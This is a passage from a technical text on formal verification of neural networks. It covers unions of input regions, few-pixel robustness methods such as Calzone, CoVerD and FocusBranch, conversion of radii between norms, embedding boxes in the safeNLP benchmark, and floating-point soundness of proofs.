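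A user can also try the box first and add the extra layers only if the solver returns a counterexample that no parameter value produces.

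## Unions of regions

Some input regions are unions of several parts. A sensor may have two permitted ranges with a gap between them, or an attacker may be able to change up to four pixels anywhere in an image. A user who wants robustness under two norms at once needs the union of two balls around the same image.

A query expresses a union as a disjunction in the precondition, which states that the input lies in part 1, or in part 2, and so on. The requirement holds on the union only if it holds on every part, so one counterexample in any part refutes it. A union of boxes and polytopes needs only linear arithmetic plus a choice between parts, and solvers already make such choices for ReLU units. Each part keeps its own arithmetic, so if one part is a disc, only that part needs squared terms.

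According to Ladner and colleagues, VNN-COMP 2026 allowed disjunctions of conjunctions in both the precondition and the condition on the outputs. A user has to expand any other combination into this form. For example, ten inputs with two permitted ranges each become 1,024 boxes.

### Two boxes, four treatments

Let A be the box [−1, 0] × [0, 1] and B the box [0, 1] × [−1, 0], the upper left and lower right quarters of the square. For the running network f(x) = ReLU(x1 + 2x2) + ReLU(2x1 + x2), the query is:

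```
(assert (or
  (and (<= -1.0 X[0]) (<= X[0] 0.0)
       (<= 0.0 X[1]) (<= X[1] 1.0))
  (and (<= 0.0 X[0]) (<= X[0] 1.0)
       (<= -1.0 X[1]) (<= X[1] 0.0))))
(assert (>= Y[0] 5.0))
```

Since f never decreases when an input rises, it reaches its maximum at (0, 1) on A and at (1, 0) on B. The maximum is 3 in both cases, so the requirement f < 5 holds on the union.

| Treatment | First upper bound on f | Exact? | Main cost |
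|---|---|---|---|
| One query per part | 3 on each box | Yes | A full query for every part |
| Disjunction in an SMT solver | 3 on each box | Yes | Up to one branch of the search per part |
| Binary variables in a MILP | 3.5 | Yes | Extra variables and looser initial bounds |
| Convex hull of the parts | 3.5 | Only if it verifies | One query, but over a larger region |
| Enclosing box | 6 | Only if it verifies | One query, over a still larger region |

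Separate queries work with any complete verifier and can run in parallel. They also let the user send discs to a quadratic solver and boxes to a linear one. In a single mixed-integer program, one disc would make the whole program quadratic.

An SMT solver chooses a part of the union in the same search that chooses the ReLU states. When a combination of choices is impossible, the solver records the reason as a new constraint. If that reason does not involve the chosen part, the solver can skip the same combination in every other part. How much work this avoids is hard to predict, because many of the recorded reasons depend on limits that come from the region. NeuralSAT uses this kind of search, known as DPLL(T).

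A mixed-integer program needs one binary variable δ for two boxes. Here δ = 0 selects A and δ = 1 selects B:

−1 + δ ≤ x1 ≤ δ

−δ ≤ x2 ≤ 1 − δ

For a union of two boxes, A and B, a binary variable δ selects the box, and each input limit is (1 − δ) times A's limit plus δ times B's. With more boxes, each box gets its own binary variable, and these variables must add up to 1. A union of general polytopes also needs either a separate copy of the inputs for each polytope or large constants that switch off the inequalities of the polytopes not chosen.

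If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, these constraints describe exactly the convex hull of the two boxes, the smallest convex region that contains both. This hull is the square restricted to −1 ≤ x1 + x2 ≤ 1. On it, both hidden inputs range over [−2, 2], and the triangle relaxation gives a bound of 3.5, as it did on the diamond. The program therefore verifies f < 5 without treating A and B as separate cases.

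A stricter requirement, such as f < 3.2, would force the solver to branch. Fixing δ = 0 alone does not lower the bound, because the triangles still use the limits for the whole union. If the solver recomputes these limits for A, the bound falls to 3.

Using the hull as the whole region gives the right answer here because f is convex, so its maximum on the hull is at a corner of one of the parts and is also 3. The function g(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1) is not convex. It never exceeds 0 on A or B but reaches 1 at (0.5, 0.5), which is in the hull but in neither box. A solver that replaced the union with its hull could not prove g < 0.5.

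The enclosing box is worse. It is the full square, where f reaches 6, so the query fails even for the convex function.

A union also makes errors in the precondition harder to notice. If a sign error empties one part, a check that the whole region is nonempty will still pass, because the solver can find points in the other parts. The user has to check each part separately.

### One aircraft property with two angle ranges

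Property φ6 of the ACAS Xu benchmark requires "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is far away. The table that MathWorks gives for the ten properties confirms that φ6 is the one with two ranges. The angle θ to the intruder satisfies

−π ≤ θ ≤ −0.7 or 0.7 ≤ θ ≤ π

The distance between the aircraft and the intruder is between 12,000 and 62,000 feet, and they are flying in almost opposite directions. The aircraft's speed is between 100 and 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder's is at most 1,200. The region excludes intruder positions within about 40 degrees on either side of straight ahead.

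Physically, the two ranges form one arc, because −π and π both mean directly behind. They are separate only because the network receives the angle as a number between −π and π.

The enclosing box would fill in the wedge and so include an intruder 12,000 feet straight ahead, closing at 2,400 feet per second and five seconds from collision. "Clear of conflict" would be poor advice there, so a counterexample from the enclosing box could be a case where the network behaves sensibly.

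A union of two boxes adds little work for a tool that already splits its input region. The MathWorks program keeps a queue of boxes to examine, so it can start with two instead of one, and it verifies φ6.

### Intervals with their own output limits

Some networks in the NN4Sys benchmark are learned indexes, which predict where a database stores a key. The specification is a collection of input intervals, each paired with an output interval that must contain the prediction.

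Suppose that keys from 0.2 to 0.3 must map to positions 40 to 60, and keys from 0.3 to 0.4 to positions 55 to 75. The query is then

(0.2 ≤ x ≤ 0.3 and (y < 40 or y > 60)) or (0.3 ≤ x ≤ 0.4 and (y < 55 or y > 75))

Each input interval must be paired with its own output conditions. If the user put the two input intervals in one disjunction and all four output conditions in another, a key of 0.25 with the correct position 50 would count as a violation, because 50 is below 55.

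Merging the input intervals would not help either. A single interval from 0.2 to 0.4 would need a single output range, and the range from 40 to 75 would let a key of 0.2 map to position 75.

The benchmark has 194 queries on 11 networks, two of which are learned indexes. The other nine estimate the size of database results or choose the quality of a video stream. Their specifications include monotonicity and limits on the prediction error.

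### Few-pixel changes

A few-pixel attack can change at most t pixels of an image, each to any permitted value. The set of images it can produce is called an L0 ball. For a fixed choice of t pixels, these images form a box in which the chosen pixels take any permitted value and the others stay fixed. The L0 ball is the union of these boxes over all choices of t pixels.

There are 15,621,558,876 ways to choose four of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image. Checking a box for each choice would take about 181 days at a thousandth of a second per box. For five pixels, the number of choices rises to 2.4 trillion.

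Using the convex hull avoids the count. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen prove that the hull of an L0 ball is the pixel range intersected with a polytope similar to an L1 ball. In this polytope, each pixel's change is expressed as a fraction of the room the pixel has in that direction, and the fractions sum to at most t. For example, with two inputs between −1 and 1 and centre 0, an attack that changes one input reaches only the points on the two axes, and the hull is the diamond-shaped L1 ball.

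A linear function is easy to maximize over the hull by computing the largest gain that each pixel allows and adding up the t largest. Any linear function has the same maximum on a set and on its hull, so this step is exact. The relaxed ReLU units introduce error, which is severe because any pixel may change by its full range.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested this bound with t = 1 on images that an exact verifier had already proved robust. With the bound, they verified 94 of 97 images for a fully connected MNIST network, 36 of 95 for a small convolutional one and none of 94 for the largest. They could not verify any of the clothing or CIFAR-10 images.

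### Fewer and larger boxes

Calzone (Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen, SPLASH 2023) instead verifies boxes with more than t free pixels. If the network's answer cannot change when 30 pixels vary freely, it cannot change when only four of those 30 do. One proof for 30 pixels therefore covers all 27,405 boxes in which four of them are free.

The difficulty is to choose the larger sets, called blocks, so that every choice of t pixels lies inside at least one of them. Mathematicians call such a collection a covering design. For seven pixels and t = 2, seven blocks of three pixels cover all 21 pairs:

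{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}

Larger blocks mean fewer boxes, but each box is harder to verify. A counterexample in a block of 30 pixels may change all 30, whereas the attacker can change at most t. When a block fails verification, Calzone therefore covers it with smaller blocks and tries again. If a block of exactly t pixels fails, Calzone checks it exactly with a mixed-integer program, which makes the method complete. Calzone chooses the block sizes after measuring, on random samples, how often blocks of each size are verified and how long they take.

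Calzone's successor CoVerD, from *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), allows blocks of different sizes within one design. In one run with four pixels, it started from 292,561 blocks averaging 34 pixels each. Including the smaller blocks needed after failures, it made 659,326 calls to a box verifier and finished in 23.5 minutes on eight GPUs. Checking every four-pixel box separately would have taken about 24,000 times as many calls. CoVerD was up to 5.1 times faster than Calzone.

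The convex hull usually fails on its own, but it is useful inside this scheme. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen changed CoVerD to use the hull's bounds to verify, within each block, only images with at most t changed pixels. CoVerD could then verify larger blocks, and its total time on its hardest benchmarks fell by a factor of 1.24 to 7.07, depending on the network.

### Fixing some of the changed pixels

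Every block in a covering design has to contain all the changed pixels. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this condition. Each part of its search has a "focus set" of pixels and a level l, and allows at most t − l changed pixels outside the focus set. With t = 5, for example, a part may fix one pixel as changed and let the other four changes fall anywhere. Only 784 such parts, which overlap heavily, cover the whole L0 ball. If one fails, the method fixes a second pixel, and so on.

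Fixing a pixel as changed tightens the bound because it uses up one of the t changes. Suppose four pixels allow gains of 9, 8, 5 and 2, and two of them may change. The bound over all choices is 9 + 8 = 17. In the part that fixes the third pixel as changed, the bound is 5 + 9 = 14.

Before the search starts, FocusBranch samples parts at every level and chooses the starting level with the lowest predicted time. The improved version of CoVerD is the special case that starts with all t changes inside the focus set.

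Deng and colleagues compared the two methods with a limit of 30 minutes per image. The table shows results for five changed pixels. The candidates are correctly classified images with no known successful attack. The average time covers only the images that FocusBranch verified.

| Network | Neurons | Candidates | FocusBranch: verified | Average time | Improved CoVerD: verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
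| MNIST, small fully connected | 384 | 73 | 70 | 5 s | 37 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,000 | 68 | 47 | 192 s | 9 |
| The same, retrained against few-pixel attacks | 1,000 | 70 | 61 | 188 s | 31 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3,604 | 67 | 67 | 49 s | 64 |
| Clothing, convolutional | 4,504 | 54 | 32 | 305 s | 6 |

Across the 11 networks in this test, FocusBranch verified 641 of 740 candidates, compared with 375 for the improved CoVerD and 100 for the original CoVerD. The time limit probably lowered the older methods' totals, since their developers had allowed five hours per image. FocusBranch can also process many parts at once on a graphics processor, which the improved CoVerD cannot, so some of the gain comes from better use of the hardware.

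With six pixels, FocusBranch verified 57% of the candidates. The largest network, with 34,688 neurons, was tractable only for three pixels, where FocusBranch verified eight of nine images in about 13 minutes each. On CIFAR-10, where three pixels amount to nine colour values, it verified four of five images.

### Collecting verified pieces

Verification can also produce a union of regions. An engineer may want to know which inputs satisfy a requirement, rather than whether all the inputs in a given region do. *LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2025) answers this with a union of verified balls. A mixed-integer program finds the violation nearest to a chosen centre, and the distance to it is the radius of the largest ball around that centre with no violation inside. The method then repeats the calculation from a new centre outside the balls it has already collected.

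On the running network with the requirement f < 5, the nearest violation to 0 in the infinity-norm is (5/6, 5/6), so the interior of the square with half-width 5/6 around 0 contains no violations. This square covers about 70% of the part of [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] where the requirement holds.

More squares can fill most of the rest, but no finite number can fill all of it, because the violations begin at the slanted line x1 + x2 = 5/3 and a square with upright sides can touch this line only at a corner. A row of squares along the line leaves a row of small triangles uncovered. Halving the width of the squares halves the total area of the triangles but doubles the number of squares.

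Chehade and colleagues found the same pattern in a three-input network that predicts power flows. Most of the balls were small, and the small ones clustered near the boundary of the safe region.

Chehade and colleagues use the infinity-norm because its cubes leave smaller gaps than round balls. They also write that it gave the largest single ball, but by the radii they report for the power-flow task, the cube is smaller than the L2 and L1 balls. The radii are 16.24 for the infinity-norm, 28.12 for L2 and 47.28 for L1, which correspond to volumes of about 34,000, 93,000 and 141,000.

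Gaps matter much more for images. On MNIST, most of the balls had a radius below 0.07. If each pixel ranges from 0 to 1, a cube with a half-width of 0.07 fills about 10^−669 of the input space, so no feasible number of cubes could cover a noticeable share of the space.

An input in a gap may violate the requirement, even if verified balls surround it on all sides. To certify a whole region, the user also needs a proof that the pieces cover it. Proving coverage is hard in many dimensions, because deciding whether a list of boxes covers a larger box is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is always true. Branch and bound avoids this problem by cutting a known region, so its pieces cover that region by construction. Covering designs also guarantee coverage by construction, through the choice of blocks.

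A ball is reliable only if the solver has found the nearest violation. For image networks, LEVIS uses a faster method that can stop at a violation slightly further away, in which case the ball contains the nearer one. In tests on a network with 894 neurons, the reported error was at most 0.004. The method took 1.3 seconds per MNIST ball in these tests, instead of 10.5. A user who needs a guarantee can run a complete verifier on each ball and shrink those that fail.

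## What "verified" covers for each shape

A positive answer covers every point of the input region and nothing outside it. Suppose a solver has verified f < 5 for the running network f(x) = ReLU(x1 + 2x2) + ReLU(2x1 + x2) on the disc of radius 1. Outside the disc, the requirement can hold, as at (0.75, 0.75), where f is 4.5, or fail, as at (0.9, 0.9), where f is 5.4.

A "verified" answer for one region applies to another without a new query only if the first region contains the second. For norm balls with the same centre, whether one contains the other depends on their radii and the number of inputs.

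### Converting a radius from one norm to another

Let d be the change from the centre. The largest change to any one input is never more than the Euclidean length of d, which is never more than the sum of the absolute changes:

‖d‖_∞ ≤ ‖d‖_2 ≤ ‖d‖_1

So for equal radii, the L1 ball lies inside the L2 ball, and the L2 ball lies inside the infinity-norm ball. All three norms agree when only one input changes. In the other direction, the difference can grow with the number of inputs n:

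‖d‖_1 ≤ √n‖d‖_2 ≤ n‖d‖_∞

The quantities here are equal when every input changes by the same amount. Together, the inequalities give the largest ball of each kind that fits inside a verified ball of radius r.

| Verified ball | Implied L1 radius | Implied L2 radius | Implied infinity-norm radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | r | r/√n | r/n |
| L2 | r | r | r/√n |
| Infinity-norm | r | r | r |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so √n is about 55.4. With the radii common in work on such images, the table becomes:

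| Verified ball | Implied L1 radius | Implied L2 radius | Implied infinity-norm radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity-norm, 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| L2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0090 (2.3/255) |
| L1, 12 | 12 | 0.217 | 0.0039 (1.0/255) |

As the first row shows, verifying a box implies little about the other norms. Within the box, all 3,072 colour values can change by up to eight brightness levels at once, but within the largest L1 ball that fits inside it, the changes can total only eight levels. Covering the whole box would require an L2 ball of radius 1.74 or an L1 ball of radius 96.4.

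### How much containment gives away

For the running network around the centre 0, the requirement f < 5 holds for every radius below 0.833 in the infinity-norm, 1.179 in L2 and 1.667 in L1. Converting each of these limits into the other norms gives:

| Starting point | L1 limit | L2 limit | Infinity-norm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity-norm | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| L2 | 1.179 | 1.179 | 0.833 |
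| L1 | 1.667 | 1.179 | 0.833 |

A user who inferred the L1 limit from the verified box would get half the true value. Inferring the box and L2 limits from the verified L1 ball would give the exact values, because (5/6, 5/6) is a nearest violation in all three norms. Both inputs change equally at that point, which makes the factors √n and n exact.

The opposite happens when a network depends on a single input. If the output were 5x1, the limit would be 1 in every norm. A proof for the box would then give the other two limits exactly, while an L1 proof would imply an infinity-norm limit of only 1/2, or 1/3,072 for a network with 3,072 inputs. Without knowing where the violations are, a user can't tell how far a converted limit falls below the true one.

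The volumes of the balls differ far more than their radii suggest. The table shows how much of the enclosing box each ball fills.

| Inputs | L2 ball | L1 ball |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 0.83% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 0.00003% |

With 3,072 inputs, the L2 ball fills about 10^−4390 of the box's volume, so a proof for the ball leaves almost all of the box unexamined. But volume is a poor guide to how useful the proof is, because the inputs that matter in practice may be concentrated in a tiny part of the space.

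### Proofs in two norms at once

A user who has verified both an L1 ball of radius a and an infinity-norm ball of radius b knows that their union contains no violation. If neither ball contains the other, the union contains a larger L2 ball than either ball does alone.

A point outside both balls must change some input by more than b and have a total change of more than a. Its Euclidean length is smallest when one input changes by b and the others share the remaining a − b equally. The limit for the L2 radius is therefore

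√(b² + (a − b)²/(n − 1))

In *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$*, Croce and Hein (2019) prove this and the corresponding formula for every p-norm. For CIFAR-10 they use a = 2 and b = 2/255, which gives 0.0368. The L1 ball alone gives 0.0361, so the second proof adds only about 2%.

The convex hull of the two balls contains a much larger L2 ball, with a radius of 0.125. For a linear classifier, the two proofs do cover the hull, because a linear function has the same maximum on a set as on its hull.

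A network with a single ReLU unit is enough to break this argument. Take

h(x) = x1 − 1 − ReLU(0.5 − x2)

and the requirement h ≤ 0. It holds on the square of half-width 1, where x1 − 1 is never positive. It also holds on the diamond of radius 1.5, because h is never more than x1 + x2 − 1.5. But at (1.25, 0.5), halfway between the square's corner (1, 1) and the diamond's corner (1.5, 0), h is 0.25. The violation sits in the dent between the two shapes.

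For a ReLU network, Croce and Hein recover the hull by shrinking both balls until they fit within a single activation pattern, where the network is affine. This gives no guarantee at the centre of the running example, because both units switch there and no ball around 0 stays within one pattern. They therefore train networks to push the pattern boundaries and the decision boundary away from the training images in both norms.

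They then tested L1, L2 and infinity-norm balls on 1,000 images per data set. The table gives the share of images for which existing verifiers proved robustness over all three balls.

| Images | Trained for both norms | Best result from other training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 79.2% | 0.1% |
| Clothing | 47.1% | 13.2% |
| Traffic signs | 47.6% | 19.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.4% | 2.0% |

Training a network for both norms reduces its accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, it misclassifies 47% of them, compared with 23% for a normally trained network. Croce and Hein also attacked normally trained networks in each norm. None of the adversarial images from the L1 attack lay in the infinity-norm ball, and none from the infinity-norm attack lay in the L1 ball, so a proof for either ball does not rule out the adversarial images found in the other.

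A later paper, *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021), uses the hull to justify training against L1 and infinity-norm attacks only. For radii of 12 and 8/255, the hull contains an L2 ball of radius 0.61, while the union contains one of only 0.22. The usual L2 target is 0.5, and the paper acknowledges that robustness on the union alone would fall short of it. Such training may well produce L2 robustness in practice, but a user who needs a guarantee has to verify the L2 ball itself.

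### Boxes around reworded sentences

The regions so far have been sets of numbers with an obvious meaning. In VNN-COMP's safeNLP benchmark, a user cares about sentences, and the region is much less closely tied to what it is meant to represent.

A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, called its embedding. A small network with 128 hidden ReLU units sorts the embeddings into two classes. One version of the network recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical queries. For each sentence, the benchmark uses the smallest box that contains the embeddings of several rewordings. Each of the 1,080 verification queries tests whether the network assigns every point in one such box to the right class.

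Sentences are discrete, so most points in a box are not the embedding of any sentence. A counterexample may be one of these points, and nobody can convert it back into words to check. The box may also miss paraphrases. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) call this mismatch the embedding gap and measure it in *NLP Verification*.

They compared fixed-size cubes around each sentence with boxes around its rewordings, after rotating the axes to make the boxes tighter. The table gives the share of boxes that the verifier ERAN proved for an ordinarily trained network. It also gives the share of 144,500 reworded robot questions and 11,209 reworded medical queries that lay in at least one box, whether or not ERAN verified that box.

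| Regions | Robot: verified | Robot: rewordings inside | Medical: verified | Medical: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, half-width 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes, half-width 0.05 | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes around rewordings | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| One large box for the class | 0% | 50.91% | 0% | 37.13% |

The smallest cubes have the highest verified share, but they contain just ten of the reworded medical queries. Casadio and colleagues describe such results as "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". The boxes around rewordings do better than cubes of similar volume, but they miss more than half of the robot questions and 71% of the medical queries. The comparison probably overstates their advantage, because some test sentences came from the same kinds of rewording that shaped the boxes.

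The boxes for the robot questions fill about 6 × 10^−23 of the box that encloses all the training sentences, yet they contain almost half of the rewordings. Volume is therefore a poor guide here to how many rewordings a region contains.

Better tools and training increase the share of these boxes that can be verified without changing what the boxes contain. On the boxes around rewordings, using the complete verifier Marabou raised the verified share to 11.69% for the robot questions and 61.57% for the medical queries. Adversarial training on such boxes raised it further, to 45.12% and 82.24%.

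In a later experiment with more varied rewordings, Marabou verified 70.61% of the medical boxes, and the verified boxes contained 70.05% of the rewordings. The two figures are also close for the other medical networks, probably because the counted sentences include those that defined the boxes. The second figure is therefore weak evidence about new sentences.

A box can also contain a sentence that belongs in the other class. Casadio and colleagues give the example "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which a chatbot produced when rewording a question about whether the user was talking to a human. If this sentence falls in a verified box, verification guarantees that the network will misclassify it as a question about the machine's identity.

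To estimate how often such errors occur, they embedded tens of thousands of reworded sentences from the opposite class. At most three of the 3,400 robot boxes contained one, and none of the medical boxes did. But this test checks only the sampled sentences, and the rewordings don't reliably keep their labels. Two annotators read 50 of the chatbot's rewordings of robot questions. One judged that 78% still had the right label, and the other 70%.

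The harm from such an error depends on the network's use. A filter that mistakes another question for one about its identity causes a needless disclosure, which Casadio and colleagues consider tolerable. If the verified class were "safe to answer", the same error would let a dangerous question through.

### One data point or a whole state space

An image or sentence query covers the inputs near one example. Verifying 10,000 such queries still leaves the gaps between their regions unchecked.

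The cersyve benchmark, based on *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* by Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), has nine control tasks with two to six state variables each. The input region for each task is the whole bounded state space. This is a box defined by the limits of each variable, so it is no harder to write down than a box of pixel noise.

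For each task, a network V marks the states from which a controller should be able to stay safe, namely those where V(x) ≤ 0. The query tests two properties in every state:

1. Constraint satisfaction: if V(x) ≤ 0, the state x itself is safe. For example, a robot is not touching an obstacle.
2. Forward invariance: if V(x) ≤ 0, then V is also at most 0 in the next state.

Together these cover every future time step. A system that starts where V ≤ 0 is still there after one step, and therefore after every later step, and each of those states is safe. Each next state must also lie in the box, because the proof doesn't apply to states outside it. Verifying a classifier around one photograph gives no comparable guarantee about the next photograph.

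The guarantee still applies to a model of the system. The benchmark builds the controller and the equations of motion into the network file, so any error in those equations carries over to the result.

Covering the whole space is feasible here because there are so few inputs. Yang and colleagues report that verifying a fairly small network for a system with four state variables can take more than two hours. A single counterexample anywhere in the box refutes the properties, and in higher dimensions counterexamples become so sparse that they are hard to find and remove.

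Retraining on counterexamples also tends to shrink the set where V ≤ 0, and in some of the experiments the set became empty. Both properties then hold trivially, as they would for an empty input region, so a user should check the size of the set as well as the solver's result.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) divides a state space into simplices, the higher-dimensional counterparts of triangles, and refines the mesh to tighten loose bounds. The simplices cover the space by construction, and the method handles larger networks than earlier methods based on SMT solvers.

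### The dispute over norm balls

Many researchers doubt that a norm ball is a good model of the input changes that occur when a network is in use. According to Ladner and colleagues, Marabou's developers proposed their benchmark of slanted digits because most research concerns hand-crafted, norm-bounded changes, while real-world shifts are less studied but of practical interest. Chehade and colleagues object to taking the input region as given, which they say can lead researchers to underestimate or overestimate where a network is robust. Boetius and Leue argue for global requirements because of a related worry.

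Simple examples support the critics. If a handwritten digit moves one pixel to the right, some pixels along the edge of the stroke can change from black to white. The infinity-norm distance is then 1, and a ball of that radius contains every possible image. A ball of radius 8/255 around an image includes finely patterned noise that a camera would almost never produce, but excludes the same image with every colour value raised by ten levels.

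One argument for norm balls is that a centre, a norm and a radius define the region completely, so two teams can pose exactly the same query and compare their answers. The certified accuracies that Kaulen and colleagues report for different training methods depend on this precision. Agreeing on a set of "realistic" disturbances is much harder, and a learned generator of them adds its own errors.

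A norm ball can also serve as a minimum test. Croce and Hein argue that small changes that seem irrelevant or invisible to people should not alter a network's decision, and that networks which fail this test are unreliable. Casadio and colleagues criticize cubes around sentences but still consider verified regions useful because each one covers a large set of unseen inputs. The power-flow benchmark involves a similar compromise, since its designers acknowledge that their changes to demand do not exactly match physical laws.

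These replies justify using norm balls to compare networks and verifiers, and in applications where an attacker can choose the noise. They do not justify using certified accuracy to predict how a classifier will perform in fog or with a dirty lens. That prediction requires a region derived from the disturbance itself, even if the region is harder to write down and fewer tools accept it.

### Edges and rounding

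Even with the right shape, the answer can depend on how the tool treats the region's edge. On the square of half-width 0.8333, the largest value of f is 6 × 0.8333 = 4.9998, so the requirement f < 5 holds. But a tool that allows a tolerance of 0.0001 on each input could return the point (0.8334, 0.8334) as a counterexample, since f is 5.0004 there. That counterexample is correct for the slightly larger square of half-width 0.8334.

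This is why VNN-COMP 2026 allows small errors in a counterexample's outputs but none in its input. The organisers run the network on the reported input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX models. On the square of half-width 0.83333, a tool that reports the upper right corner would get full points, because f is 4.99998 there, within 0.0001 of the limit.

Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference run uses rounded numbers, so the outcome for an input very close to the limit can change with the order of the calculations. Specifying the software makes the verdict reproducible, but the verdict still depends on which software is chosen.

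The same problem affects proofs. Many solvers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers run it with floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. The running example is small enough to show the difference exactly.

Let h be the largest 32-bit floating-point number below 5/6, about 0.83333331. Over the real numbers, f is at most 6h, or about 4.9999999, on the square of half-width h, so a solver can prove that f < 5. At the corner (h, h), the exact value of x1 + 2x2 is 3h, or about 2.49999994, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 2.5. The same happens to 2x1 + x2, so the network returns exactly 5 when it runs in 32-bit arithmetic. This violates the requirement, even though the proof is correct over the real numbers.

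In a large network, rounding occurs at every unit and the errors can build up. Verifiers may round too. α,β-CROWN computes its bounds in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point, so a bound very close to the limit could be wrong. Programming errors can also produce wrong bounds. The competition's SoundnessBench tests for false proofs with queries that contain deliberately hidden counterexamples. These are hard to find with the usual attacks, so a faulty verifier is more likely to miss them and report "verified".

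One remedy is to prove a slightly tighter bound than necessary. A proof of f < 4.999 over the real numbers also guarantees f < 5 for the 32-bit version of this small network, because its rounding errors on the square are below one millionth. For a deep network, the user needs a reliable bound on the rounding error before choosing the margin.

In version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, a user can also declare a query's inputs and outputs as 32-bit floating-point numbers instead of real numbers. A solver that accepts such a query has to account for rounding before it reports "unsat". Roy and colleagues point out that version 1.0 had no way to specify the number type, which left room for ambiguity and unsound results.
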